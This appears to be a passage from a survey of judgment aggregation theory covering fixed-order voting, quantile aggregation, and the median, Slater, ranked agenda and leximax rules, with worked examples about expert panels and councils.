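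Each group contained different people, so the results don't show that anyone would switch procedures from one case to the next. Bonnefon (2009) tested this in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* by giving the same people two versions of a case. In one experiment, 260 people decided whether an employee was "competent and motivated", given seven evaluations with the same pattern as before. After two unrelated tasks, they saw the same table with the words changed to "incompetent" and "unmotivated". The conclusion that follows from separate votes on competence and motivation was reached by 61% in the positive version and 45% in the negative version.

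A second experiment, with 244 other people, used "or" instead of "and". Three of the seven evaluators thought the employee competent and three thought him motivated, but five thought he was at least one of the two. The description therefore passes in a single vote but fails if the two traits are voted on separately. The single vote's conclusion was chosen by 57% of participants in the positive version and 44% in the negative one. In both experiments, more people accepted a flattering description than an unflattering one with the same support.

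The participants were ordinary adults, not judges, and all of them saw the positive version first, so the order may have affected their choices. Bonnefon also offers a more charitable explanation than leniency. People may think it worse to wrongly deny that someone is competent than to wrongly affirm it, and so choose the procedure less likely to make that mistake. On either explanation, people's choice of procedure depended on which conclusion was at stake, which is a good reason for a group to fix its procedure before anybody knows the votes.

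Some older evidence supports taking issues separately, although it concerns discussion rather than voting. Bonnefon cites a 1983 study by Hastie and colleagues, in which juries that discussed the evidence before the verdict worked more thoroughly and were more satisfied with their deliberation. In a 1991 experiment by Kameda, people on the losing side accepted the outcome more readily after discussing the elements of the case one by one.

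### Voting in a fixed order

A group does not need to divide its agenda into premises and conclusions if it can put the propositions in order. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studies a procedure in which earlier decisions bind later ones:

1. Take the next proposition in the order.
2. If the answers already adopted imply a yes or a no, adopt that answer, whatever the members think.
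3. Otherwise, vote on the proposition and adopt the result.

The outcome is always consistent, because the group never adopts an answer that contradicts its earlier ones. If the group has an odd number of members and decides by majority, the outcome is also complete. The premise-based procedure is the special case in which the group votes on the premises first, and those answers determine the rest.

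The weakness of this procedure is *path dependence*, meaning the outcome can change with the order of the propositions. In List's example, a government's three ministers agree that they can raise spending in two areas without raising taxes, but not in three.

| | More for education | More for health | More for defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
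| Minister 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out an increase, approves more money for education and health, and then has to refuse the extra defence spending that two of the three ministers support. If it votes on taxes last, it approves all three spending increases and must then raise taxes, which every minister opposes.

The order can also lead a group to reason backwards. Suppose that in the government with the weapons question, majorities deny that the country has the weapons, accept that action is right if and only if the country has them, and favour action. If the government takes these questions in this order, it decides against action. If it takes them in the reverse order, it concludes that the country must have the weapons. Dietrich and List find this "more disturbingly" wrong than the first result, since the government settles a question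 of fact on the basis of its own policy.

In the seventeen-member example, majority voting in a fixed order can give three different outcomes:

| Order | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, A, B, E | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A, B, C, D, E | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, D, C, E | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The panel overrules whichever of the conflicting majority judgments it reaches last, however large the majority. In the third order it overrules C, although C has thirteen supporters, more than any other answer.

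List proves that two orders can lead to opposite answers on some proposition exactly when the results of the separate votes, taken together, are inconsistent. In that case, some results imply one answer and others imply the opposite, so whoever sets the order can determine the answer by choosing which results come first. If the results are consistent, everything the group adopts under any order follows from them, so no two orders can produce opposite answers. A group could prevent such reversals by raising its quotas until the results are always consistent, but quotas that high can leave some propositions unanswered.

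Path dependence can also affect a single person. List imagines someone who is inclined to think that young people should be free to plan their own lives, that this freedom rules out compulsory national service, that national service reduces crime, and that it is justified if it reduces crime. Whether he ends up for or against national service depends on which pair of thoughts he considers first. He can remove this dependence by noticing the conflict and changing his mind about one of the four. Each minister's views are already consistent, so none of them has such a conflict to resolve.

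Whether path dependence is a serious objection depends on where the order comes from. List thinks a fixed order is most plausible when the earlier propositions are logically or epistemically more basic than the later ones, or when the law gives force to precedent. A government may also need to honour its commitments if it is to stay credible, or may find them too costly to reverse. These reasons don't apply when a chair picks the order for convenience, and a chair who wants a particular result can often choose an order that produces it. Members may also have reason to misstate their views on an early proposition to influence a later one.

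### Judgments about quantities

In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List apply the same approach to numerical estimates, combining them one variable at a time. A group can take the mean of its members' estimates, the median, or another *quantile*, such as the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest. The median corresponds to majority voting, since with an odd number of members it is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. Other quantiles correspond to quotas, because on a yes-or-no question coded as 1 and 0 they require more or fewer votes for a yes than the median does.

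None of these methods guarantees consistent figures, as the medians of the three economists in the first section showed. Their full estimates were:

| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Economist 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Economist 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |
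| Mean | €103,000 | 30 million | about €3,016 billion |

The means fail too, since €103,000 times 30 million is €3,090 billion.

Dietrich and List prove a general impossibility theorem for such problems. If some minimal inconsistent set contains values for three or more variables, no rule can accept every profile of consistent estimates, always return consistent estimates, treat members equally, aggregate each variable separately and meet two further conditions. The first is neutrality between any two sets of estimates that divide the group. The second is that the outcome stays the same if a member adopts it as her own view. The mean violates the second condition. If half the members estimate 10 and half 20, the mean is 15, but it rises if a member who said 10 switches to 15.

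Group members can also gain by exaggerating when the group uses the mean. Economist 2 thinks that output per worker is €87,000, below the mean of €103,000. By reporting €57,000, she could lower the mean to €93,000. She could not move the median this way, because her estimate is already below it. No one can gain by misreporting when the group takes the median or another quantile of each variable separately, but the results may be inconsistent. Dietrich and List show that a rule that accepts every consistent profile can prevent manipulation only if it treats the variables separately and satisfies the condition that the mean violates. Therefore, on the agendas their theorem covers, no rule that is immune to manipulation can meet the other four requirements.

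The probability that the median is exactly right approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that members judge independently and with equal skill, and that each has more than a 50% chance of not overestimating any given variable and more than a 50% chance of not underestimating it. Inconsistency then becomes rare, because the true values are consistent.

Dietrich and List themselves call these assumptions "very unrealistic". The two chances can both exceed one-half only if each member has some chance of naming the exact value, which makes more sense for rounded figures than for fine measurements. Members also often share evidence that may mislead them all. Dietrich and List therefore prove a second result, in which members only tend to be competent and are misled in some situations. Larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy generally levels off below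 certainty.

The median does give consistent figures if, for any two members, one's estimates are at least as high as the other's on every variable. The group then adopts the middle member's estimates, as in the line-up described earlier. The economists do not fit this pattern, because economist 1's estimate is higher than economist 3's for output per worker but lower for the number of workers.

They could instead choose two variables as premises, take the medians for those and calculate the third. If the premises are output per worker and the number of workers, GDP is €2,756 billion. If the premises are GDP and the number of workers, GDP stays at its median of €2,900 billion and output per worker rises to about €111,500. Deriving GDP from the other two is fairly natural here, but Dietrich and List doubt that a complex system such as the climate or a whole economy always offers such a clear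 starting point.

In all these methods, each member gives a single number. In *Numerical Judgment Aggregation*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Smits (2025) lets members express uncertainty by reporting a range for each variable. The mean rule averages the lower and upper ends of the ranges separately, and the median rule takes the median of each. Other rules depend on the support for each individual value, and Smits characterises those that accept a value when enough members include it in their ranges. Smits also allows constraints in the form of equations and inequalities, such as the one that ties GDP to the other two variables.

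When people give ranges rather than single numbers, a majority may support two separate ranges. Suppose three economists put output per worker at €80,000 to €100,000, €90,000 to €120,000, and €110,000 to €130,000. The median rule gives €90,000 to €120,000, but a majority supports only the values from €90,000 to €100,000 and from €110,000 to €120,000. Any single range that covers both parts must include the values strictly between €100,000 and €110,000, which two of the three economists rule out. Smits studies "repair operations" that turn such split results into a single range or number, and asks which properties of the original rule they preserve.

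## Staying as close as possible to the majority: the Condorcet, Slater and median rules

Voting on the premises first, or in a fixed order, requires somebody to classify or order the propositions before the vote. A group with no good reason to put one proposition ahead of another can instead adopt the majority set if it is consistent, and otherwise choose the consistent judgment set closest to it. The Condorcet, Slater and median rules each define "closest" differently.

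### Why the majority's answers might carry authority

In *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, Nehring and Pivato (2013) consider a self-governing group whose members still disagree after discussion. The members cannot settle the disagreement by establishing who is right, so they need a procedure, and because they are equals, it must rely equally on all of them. Nehring and Pivato also assume what they call "democratic agnosticism". Members have an equal say because they belong to the group, not because they are equally wise, so the result should depend as little as possible on how well any one of them judges.

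If the members rank several options and agree on the order of all but one, a, then following the majority on each pair puts a at the median of the places they gave it. A member who already ranks a below that place cannot push it further down by ranking it last, but she can still lower its score under the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

Nehring and Pivato ask what majority rule could mean when the majority set is inconsistent, without trying to prove that majorities ought to prevail. They think majority rule is more plausible as a way to resolve disagreement than as a way to add up people's welfare. In the published version (2019), they describe the aim as finding the "impartially most plausible consensus view", which sounds more like a search for the right answer than a settlement among equals.

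### Three rules

The *Condorcet rule* keeps any consistent part of the majority set that would become inconsistent if any other majority answer were added. It returns every consistent judgment set that contains such a part. For the panel of seventeen, the majority set accepts A, B, C and E and rejects D. The panel can restore consistency by giving up the rejection of D, by giving up C, or by giving up both A and B, so the rule returns three outcomes.

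The panel reached the same three outcomes by voting in different orders. In a group of odd size, fixed-order voting adopts each majority answer unless the answers already adopted rule it out, so it always ends with a maximal consistent part of the majority set. The group can reach any such part by voting on its propositions first. The Condorcet rule therefore takes away the chair's power to choose the order, but it returns every outcome the chair could have produced.

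The *Slater rule* chooses the consistent judgment sets that contain the largest number of majority answers. The *median rule* also counts how many people gave each answer. In the notation of Lang and colleagues, it chooses the consistent judgment sets J that maximise

sum of N(P, φ) over all answers φ in J

| Outcome | Majorities overruled | Majority answers kept | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
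| Accept all five | D | 4 | 10 + 10 + 13 + 6 + 10 = 49 |
| Accept A, B and E only | C | 4 | 10 + 10 + 4 + 11 + 10 = 45 |
| Accept C and E only | A and B | 3 | 7 + 7 + 13 + 11 + 10 = 48 |

The Slater rule returns a tie between accepting all five propositions and accepting only A, B and E. The median rule accepts all five, by 49 to 48.

We can also compare the outcomes by how much support they lose relative to the majority set, which has a total support of 54. Overruling a majority lowers this total by its margin, the difference between the two sides. Overruling the majority against D lowers it by 11 − 6 = 5. Overruling the majorities for A and B lowers it by 3 each, or 6 together, and overruling the one for C lowers it by 9. The median rule picks the outcome with the smallest total loss, which here means overruling one fairly clear majority rather than two narrow ones.

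With an odd number of members, every outcome of the Slater and median rules is also an outcome of the Condorcet rule. If another consistent judgment set followed all the same majorities and one more, it would contain more majority answers and have greater total support, so both rules would prefer it. All three rules also return the majority set whenever it is consistent, because no other judgment set agrees with the majority on every question.

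### From support to distance

The median rule is also the rule that minimises the total Hamming distance to the members' judgment sets. Let the agenda have k propositions. A judgment set J agrees with a given member on some of them and differs from her on the rest, so her agreements with J and her distance from J add up to k. Adding over all n members gives

total support for J + total distance from J = nk

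Since nk is the same for every J, the judgment set with the greatest support has the smallest total distance. For the panel, nk is 85. The set that accepts all five is at distance 0 from the bloc of six, 2 from each of the four and 4 from each of the seven, so its total distance is 36, which is 85 − 49. The set that accepts only C and E has a total distance of 37.

Pigozzi took the idea of minimising distance from belief merging. In 1998 the computer scientists Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez set out postulates for merging conflicting sources, and the following year they extended them to cases where the result must satisfy an outside constraint. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* explains, one group of their methods measures how far each permitted result is from each source, then combines those distances into a single figure for that result.

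The second step can follow different ideas of fairness. Suppose two of three friends want to give someone both a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's *majority* operators, which include the median rule, minimise total dissatisfaction, so the friends buy both presents and the dissenter is disappointed twice. Their *arbitration* operators spread dissatisfaction evenly, so the friends buy one present and each friend is disappointed once.

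In the court case, the unlawful majority set 110 has the smallest total distance, 3. The constraint excludes it, and 111, 100 and 010 then tie at 4, while 000 is at 5. The court gets consistent answers but still needs a tie-breaker to decide whether the defendant is liable. Unlike judgment aggregation, belief merging has no fixed agenda, and a source may leave questions open or even violate the constraint and still influence the result.

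Miller and Osherson (2009), in *Methods for distance-based judgment aggregation*, compared four methods that can each be used with many different distance measures. With the Hamming distance, Prototype is the median rule, and Endpoint, which picks the consistent judgment set nearest to the majority set, is the Slater rule. The other two methods, Full and Output, make the smallest change to the profile that makes its majority set consistent. Only Full requires the altered individual judgment sets to be consistent.

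On the panel, Full and Output both accept all five propositions. If three of the experts who blame only the filters also accepted D, it would have nine votes and the contradiction would disappear. Those three would still be consistent, since the factory could be leaking without the solvent having reached either well. Miller and Osherson mainly show that only one of the four methods, which nobody had considered before, satisfies three attractive properties for every reasonable measure of distance. A group that wants to minimise distance therefore also has to choose what to measure the distance between.

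### Supermajority efficiency

In the panel's case, the Slater rule treats overruling thirteen people on C as no worse than overruling eleven on D. Nehring and Pivato's condition of *supermajority efficiency* rules this out. One outcome dominates another if, for every threshold q, it follows at least as many majorities of size q or larger, and for some q it follows more. An outcome is supermajority efficient if no consistent judgment set dominates it.

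| Majorities followed, by size | 13 or more | 11 or more | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all five | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Accept A, B and E only | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Accept C and E only | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Accepting all five dominates accepting only A, B and E, which rules out one of the two Slater outcomes. Accepting all five does not dominate accepting only C and E, which follows more majorities of eleven or more but fewer of ten or more. Supermajority efficiency allows both of these outcomes because it does not determine how many small majorities are worth one larger one.

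For rankings of three options, the condition usually leaves a single outcome. In Nehring and Pivato's example, 40% of the members rank the options a, b, c; 35% rank them b, c, a; and 25% rank them c, a, b. Majorities of 65% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. Every ranking overrules at least one of these majorities, and the ranking a, b, c overrules only the smallest. With four or more options, a group may have to choose between overruling one large majority and overruling two smaller ones, as the panel does.

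A rule could make such choices erratically and still be supermajority efficient. *Ensemble supermajority efficiency* prevents this by considering several problems with the same agenda at once. If we apply the rule to each problem, the combined answers must be supermajority efficient for the combined problem.

Suppose the panel faces its original problem and also a second one at another site, where one of the four experts who doubt the filter failure has joined the bloc of seven. At the second site, nine experts say that solvent has reached each well, and eleven still reject D. A rule might accept only C and E at the first site, overriding two majorities of ten to follow one of eleven, but accept all five at the second, overriding one majority of eleven to follow two of nine. Each decision is supermajority efficient on its own, but the combined outcome is dominated, because reversing both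 decisions would let the panel follow two majorities of ten and one of eleven instead of two of nine and one of eleven. The median rule makes the better pair of choices. It accepts all five at the first site, by a total of 49 to 48, and only C and E at the second, by 50 to 47.

### The case for the median rule

Nehring and Pivato (2018; journal version 2022) prove in *The median rule in judgement aggregation* that, if the possible profiles are varied enough, the median rule is the only rule that satisfies ensemble supermajority efficiency, reinforcement and *continuity*. A profile here gives the share of the group that holds each judgment set. Continuity requires that if an outcome wins at every profile in a series that comes ever closer to some profile, it also wins at that profile. For example, if a very large group merges with a small enough one, the merged group must choose among the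 outcomes that the large group would have chosen.

Nehring and Pivato call their requirement on the profiles *thickness*, meaning that no single linear equation relates the support for different propositions in every profile. The court's agenda and the panel's agenda are both thick. An election in which everybody must name exactly three committee members is not thick, because the votes always add up to three times the number of voters. The requirement applies only to the judgments people may submit, so it is met if voters may approve as many candidates as they like, even though the committee must still have three members.

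The proof first uses ensemble supermajority efficiency and continuity to show that the rule is an *additive majority rule*. Such a rule gives each majority a value that increases with its margin, and it chooses the judgments that maximise the sum of these values. The proof then uses reinforcement to show that the values increase linearly with the margin.

To show this, Nehring and Pivato look at profiles where exactly two outcomes tie. Reinforcement and continuity imply that these profiles lie on a flat surface. Moving along the surface preserves the tie, so a small gain in support on one proposition must exactly offset an equal loss on another, whatever the initial margins. An extra vote therefore counts as much on a lopsided question as on a close one, as it does under the median rule. The argument requires two tied outcomes that differ on at least three propositions, so that the margins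 can vary separately. If the agenda has no such pair, a different geometric argument gives the same result.

None of the three conditions is redundant. Additive majority rules with smoothly curved values satisfy all of them except reinforcement. Scoring rules, discussed later, satisfy reinforcement and continuity but usually violate ensemble supermajority efficiency. Breaking the median rule's ties by a fixed ranking of outcomes violates only continuity.

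How convincing the theorem is depends mostly on reinforcement, which Nehring and Pivato view in two ways. If the group wants a compromise, the distance between the outcome and a member's own judgment set measures the burden on that member. An outcome that minimises the total burden in each of two groups also minimises it in the merged group. This is a good argument for reinforcement if one already accepts that burdens should be added up. A group that cares most about its unhappiest member does not accept this and would prefer something closer to arbitration.

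The argument is weaker if the group wants a consensus, meaning the view an impartial observer would infer from everybody's judgments. Suppose one half of a group is unanimous on some question and the other half is almost evenly split, but both halves reach the same outcome. The merged group then has a clear but not unanimous majority on that question. This is different evidence from what either half provided, so an observer might reasonably draw a new conclusion.

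For this case, Nehring and Pivato offer a different condition, *judgement consistency*. If a change of mind in part of the group tips the balance from one outcome to another, the same change should favour the second outcome in the same way whatever the rest of the group thinks. Together with continuity, this condition implies reinforcement, so the theorem still holds. Nehring and Pivato present judgement consistency as a sensible default rather than something every observer must accept. An observer who regards near-unanimity as especially strong evidence has a reason to reject it.

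H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved a similar theorem for rankings in 1978. It requires reinforcement, equal treatment of the options, and agreement with the majorities whenever they are consistent. Equal treatment is a powerful condition for rankings, because we can swap any two options without changing the problem. Most agendas have few such symmetries, and Nehring and Pivato's theorem does not need them, but most of its conditions are stronger than Young and Levenglick's.

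### Unequal propositions and near-duplicates

Supermajority efficiency assumes that all propositions are equally important. In slides from 2011, also titled *Majority Rule in the Absence of a Majority*, Nehring and Pivato list this assumption separately, call it parity, and note that it is not always plausible when some propositions are premises and others conclusions. A court may well care more about its verdict than about any one finding, or the reverse, but the median rule gives votes on each the same weight.

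Treating propositions equally also makes the outcome depend on how finely they divide the subject. The panel votes on two wells, and every expert gives the same answer for both. If the water authority had asked only about the northern well, accepting all four remaining propositions would have a total support of 39, and accepting only C and E would have 41. The panel would then conclude that the solvent has not reached the well, although no expert has changed her mind. Asking about the second well reverses this, because accepting the leak then lets the panel agree with two narrow majorities instead of one. With enough near-duplicate propositions, the median rule can even overrule a unanimous answer.

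The Slater rule is also sensitive to duplicates. Without the southern well, its two-way tie becomes a three-way tie. The Condorcet rule returns the same three outcomes, apart from the missing proposition, because its result doesn't depend on how many majorities are overruled.

Nehring and Pivato reply by giving each proposition a weight. The weighted median rule multiplies the support for each answer by the weight of its proposition before adding up the total. If the panel gives each well a weight of one half and everything else a weight of 1, overruling both wells lowers the total by 3 instead of 6, and the panel accepts only C and E. The result is the same for any weight on the wells below five-sixths. Adding an exact duplicate of a proposition has the same effect as doubling its weight, so a group that chooses its weights openly can correct for duplicates it has noticed.

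Weights can also distinguish premises from conclusions. In the court case, all three majorities have a margin of one vote. If the obligation and the action each weigh more than liability, the defendant is liable under the weighted median rule, as he is under the premise-based procedure. If liability weighs more, he is not liable, and the two possible reasons are tied. If the premises have enough weight, the rule gives the same result as the premise-based procedure in every profile.

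Some problems have natural weights. A town might need one rule for its swimming pool even though the right decision varies from case to case. The voters could judge each type of case separately, and the town could weight their judgments by how often each type occurs. A department that ranks job applicants separately on research, teaching and service could use weights its university has already set. When the best policy depends on an unknown, such as the future price of oil, voters could judge the policy for each possible price, with the probability of that price as the weight.

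The theorem is harder to extend to weighted propositions because it then needs not only a varied set of profiles but also conditions on how the permitted outcomes lie relative to one another. One version requires two permitted outcomes that differ on at least three propositions and have no other permitted outcome between them. Nehring and Pivato show that the theorem can fail for a committee that must have between a minimum and a maximum number of members, when some candidates are given more weight than others. In that case, a rule that multiplies each weight by the square of the margin, or by almost any other power of it, also satisfies the weighted versions of their conditions.

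The court's agenda has the same problem. The only inconsistent majority set it allows is 110, so the court only has to choose which single majority to overrule. Suppose liability has a weight of 4 and each premise a weight of 1. A rule that compares weight times squared margin reaches the same decisions as a median rule that gives liability a weight of 2 and each premise a weight of 1. The squared-margin rule therefore satisfies reinforcement and the other conditions, although it is not the median rule for the chosen weights. The conditions support a weighted median rule for the court but do not determine how much weight liability should have.

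A group also cannot avoid this by replacing weights with duplicates. Exact duplicates always receive the same support, so the agenda is no longer thick and the original theorem does not apply. The theorem also takes the weights as given. Whoever sets them, or decides how many wells to ask about, can influence the result much as a chair does by setting the order of votes. As with that order, a group should settle these matters before it knows the judgments.

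### Rankings, winners and budgets

When the judgment sets are rankings, the three rules become known voting methods. The median rule becomes the Kemeny rule, which returns the ranking with the smallest total disagreement with the voters' rankings. The Slater rule keeps its name and returns the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise majorities. The options ranked first in at least one outcome of the Condorcet rule form the *top cycle*, the smallest set in which every option beats every option outside the set.

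These results require the group to return a ranking because its members submit rankings. Endriss (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, separates the *rationality constraint*, which limits what each member may submit, from the *feasibility constraint*, which limits what the group may adopt. Either constraint can be the stricter one. For example, it might be irrational for one person to support both subsidies for health education and tax breaks for fast-food chains, yet a legislature could adopt both as a compromise.

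In Endriss's example, a council of five considers a school refurbishment, a summer of culture and a car park. Each councillor recommends at least one project, but the budget cannot cover all three.

| | School | Culture | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Councillor 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Councillor 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Councillor 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Councillor 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
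| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Councillors don't have to consider the budget when they judge each project on its merits, so nobody has been inconsistent. The median rule returns a tie between the school with the culture programme and the school with the car park, each with a total support of 9. Endriss suggests that the council might prefer the school with the car park, because the other option goes against councillor 2 on all three projects.

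Majority voting is safe in this setting if two requirements are met. First, everything that a member may submit must be feasible for the group. The council fails this requirement because councillor 5 recommends all three projects. Second, if feasibility requires at least one answer from a set of three or more, and no smaller set would do, this condition must follow from a rationality constraint involving at most two answers.

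Separating the constraints also produces more voting rules. For example, voters may submit full rankings while the group only has to name one winner and treats all the other options as tied.

| The group returns | Condorcet rule | Slater rule | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full ranking | Top cycle | Slater | Kemeny |
| One winner, the rest level | Uncovered set | Copeland | Borda |

The Copeland rule elects the option that wins the most pairwise contests. An option x is in the *uncovered set* if no other option beats everything that x beats and at least one more option.

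The Borda rule's appearance is surprising, since Nehring and Pivato use it as their standard example of a rule that does not follow majorities. In Endriss's proof, the agenda asks, for every ordered pair of options, whether the first is at least as good as the second. The outcome "x wins and the rest are tied" agrees with a voter on two of these propositions for each option she ranks below x, plus a number that is the same whichever option wins. Maximising total support therefore means choosing the option with the most Borda points. The group can no longer return a ranking, even when the majorities form a consistent one, so the Borda winner can lose a head-to-head majority vote to another option.

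## Giving the largest majorities priority: the ranked agenda and leximax rules

In the seventeen-member example, the median rule overrules the eleven experts who deny that there is both a leak and a filter failure (D). It does so to follow two majorities of ten, who say that solvent has reached the wells (A and B). One can object that a majority of eleven should take priority over any number of majorities of ten. The ranked agenda and leximax rules follow this view, and never give up a larger majority to follow several smaller ones.

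### Adopting answers in order of support

The *ranked agenda rule* goes through all the answers, each yes and each no, starting with the one that has the most support. It adopts an answer if that answer is consistent with those it has already adopted, and otherwise skips it. For the panel, this works as follows:

| Answer | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to C | 13 | Adopt |
| No to D | 11 | Adopt |
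| Yes to A | 10 | Skip, because C without D means no leak |
| Yes to B | 10 | Skip, for the same reason |
| Yes to E | 10 | Adopt |
| No to A, no to B | 7 each | Adopt |

The panel therefore accepts only C and E. The tie between A, B and E makes no difference here. When the order of tied answers does matter, the rule returns every outcome that some order produces.

The ranked agenda rule is fixed-order voting in which the votes, rather than a chair, determine the order, so every outcome is also an outcome of the Condorcet rule. Some outcomes, including the one in this example, are not outcomes of the Slater rule.

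The rule skips an answer only if it conflicts with adopted answers that each have at least as much support. The panel can therefore tell the ten experts who think solvent has reached the northern well that their answer was skipped because it contradicts two others, which have thirteen and eleven supporters. Under the median rule, the panel has no such reason to give the eleven who reject D.

Unlike under the median rule, the number of wells on the agenda does not affect the result. Exact duplicates have equal support, and answering one settles the other, so adding duplicates does not change the remaining answers.

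### Leximax

The *leximax rule* compares outcomes by counting the unanimous answers in each, then the answers that all but one member gave, and so on down to the smallest majorities. At the first level where the counts differ, the outcome with more answers wins. For the panel, accepting all five and accepting only C and E both include the answer with thirteen supporters, but only the second includes the one with eleven, so leximax selects the second, as the ranked agenda rule does.

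Lang and colleagues give a profile of fifteen members for which the two rules differ. The profile could represent fifteen engineers who inspect a pumping station and judge whether the pump is faulty, whether the valve is faulty, whether certain pairs of parts are both faulty, and whether the roof leaks.

| | Pump | Valve | Pump and valve | Pump and sensor | Valve and sensor | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
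| 5 members | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 members | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 members | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 member | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (10) | Yes (10) | No (10) | Yes (9) | Yes (9) | Yes (14) |

The ranked agenda rule first accepts that the roof is leaking. Three answers then tie at ten: the pump is faulty, the valve is faulty, and they are not both faulty. Any two of these rule out the third, so the rule returns three outcomes, one for each pair it could accept first.

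| Outcome | Answers with 14 | Answers with 10 | Answers with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pump and sensor faulty, valve sound | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Valve and sensor faulty, pump sound | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Leximax accepts everything, because that outcome follows both majorities of nine. The ranked agenda rule cannot break the tie this way, because at a given level of support it prefers one outcome to another only if the first contains all the answers in the second and at least one more.

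The two outcomes that leximax drops are not supermajority efficient, so the ranked agenda rule can violate that condition. Nehring and Pivato note that the two rules agree whenever no two majorities are the same size, but that in a finite group the ranked agenda rule can easily leave many more ties than leximax.

A drawback of counting is that it makes leximax sensitive to duplicates among answers with equal support. If the agenda included the question of whether the pump and the valve were both faulty twice, each outcome with the answer no would have three answers at level ten instead of two. Leximax would then reject the outcome it now chooses, while the ranked agenda rule would still return the same three outcomes.

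### Ranked pairs and maximin

When the judgment sets are rankings, the ranked agenda rule becomes *ranked pairs*, a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. It adopts the pairwise majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.

Under the weaker constraint that some option must be better than each of the others, the ranked agenda rule instead becomes *maximin*, which elects the option whose worst pairwise result is best. Each time the rule adopts a majority judgment, it eliminates the losing option as overall winner, and the last option left is the one whose heaviest defeat is lightest. Leximax gives refinements of both voting rules.

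The choice of constraint can change which option wins. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by about two to one, while all three beat d by 51% to 49%. Ranked pairs puts d last. Under maximin, the three large majorities rule out a, b and c, so d wins although it loses to every other option.

### The case for using support

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014), in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, argue more generally that groups should consider how many votes each claim receives. In their opening example, seven people vote on a, on b, and on the claim that a and b are not both true. The first two get five votes each and the third gets four. All three have majorities but they cannot all be true, and the third's lower support is a reason to reject it.

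Suppose the group also votes on an unrelated proposition c, and the same four people accept it. Nothing conflicts with c, so the group should accept it. Systematicity forbids accepting c, because the group has rejected another proposition with the same supporters.

Everaere and colleagues would replace systematicity with *swap optimality*. If nobody abstains, this condition rules out any outcome in which reversing two answers would be consistent and increase their combined support. The Slater rule fails this test on the panel. One of its two outcomes rejects both C and D, with a combined support of 4 + 11 = 15. Accepting both instead would be consistent and have a combined support of 13 + 6 = 19.

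Everaere and colleagues find it "rather astonishing" that so few earlier methods use support, and name the ranked agenda rule as the most notable exception. This seems overstated, since the median rule uses only support from the votes, and their own classification includes it. They define a family of *ranked majority* rules, which score an outcome by combining the levels of support for its answers. Adding these numbers gives the median rule, counting those above half of the group gives the Slater rule, and comparing them from the largest down gives leximax. The ranked agenda rule is not in the family, although every leximax outcome is also a ranked agenda outcome.

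Comparing the numbers from the smallest up gives another member of the family, *leximin*. Everaere and colleagues prove that leximin and leximax always agree if nobody abstains. Leximin aims to avoid poorly supported answers and leximax to secure well-supported ones, but without abstentions these aims coincide, because overruling thirteen of seventeen experts means adopting an answer that only four support.

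Leximax and leximin can disagree when members abstain. Suppose two propositions must be either both true or both false. Five members accept the first and one rejects it, and all six abstain on the second. Four others reject the second and abstain on the first. Accepting both propositions has supports of 5 and 0, while rejecting both has supports of 1 and 4. Leximax compares the largest supports first and accepts both because 5 is more than 4, while leximin starts with the smallest and rejects both because 1 is more than 0.

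### Gain functions

Nehring and Pivato's additive majority rules, which add up values that increase with the margins, connect the median rule with leximax. The *gain function* g turns each margin into its value, and the rule chooses the consistent judgment sets J that maximise

sum of g(N(P, φ) − N(P, not φ)) over all answers φ in J

An answer that overrules a majority has a negative margin. If g leaves the margins unchanged, the result is the median rule. Other gain functions raise the size of the margin to some power and keep its sign. On the panel, C has a margin of 9, rejecting D has 5, and A, B and E have 3 each.

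| Outcome | Square roots | Plain margins | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all five | 6.0 | 3 + 3 + 9 − 5 + 3 = 13 | 9 + 9 + 81 − 25 + 9 = 83 |
| Accept C and E only | 3.5 | −3 − 3 + 9 + 5 + 3 = 11 | −9 − 9 + 81 + 25 + 9 = 97 |
| Accept A, B and E only | 4.4 | 3 + 3 − 9 + 5 + 3 = 5 | 9 + 9 − 81 + 25 + 9 = −29 |

With plain margins, accepting all five wins by 13 to 11. With signed squares, it loses by 83 to 97, because overruling one margin of 5 now lowers the total more than overruling two margins of 3. The result changes when the margins are raised to a power of about 1.36. No gain function makes the panel accept only A, B and E, because accepting all five dominates that outcome.

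The gain function also determines where an extra vote counts most. If one expert changes her mind in favour of C, its margin rises from 9 to 11. The same change on A raises its margin from 3 to 5. With plain margins, each change adds 2 points. With squared margins, the change on C adds 40 points and the change on A adds 16, while with square roots the change on A adds more. Nehring and Pivato call rules like the one using squares *agreement-focused* and rules like the one using square roots *disagreement-focused*.

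They find agreement-focused rules intuitively attractive, especially near unanimity, where a single dissenter turns complete agreement into disagreement. Disagreement-focused rules seem less plausible to them but "not outlandish", because on a closely contested question one change of mind can decide which side has the majority.

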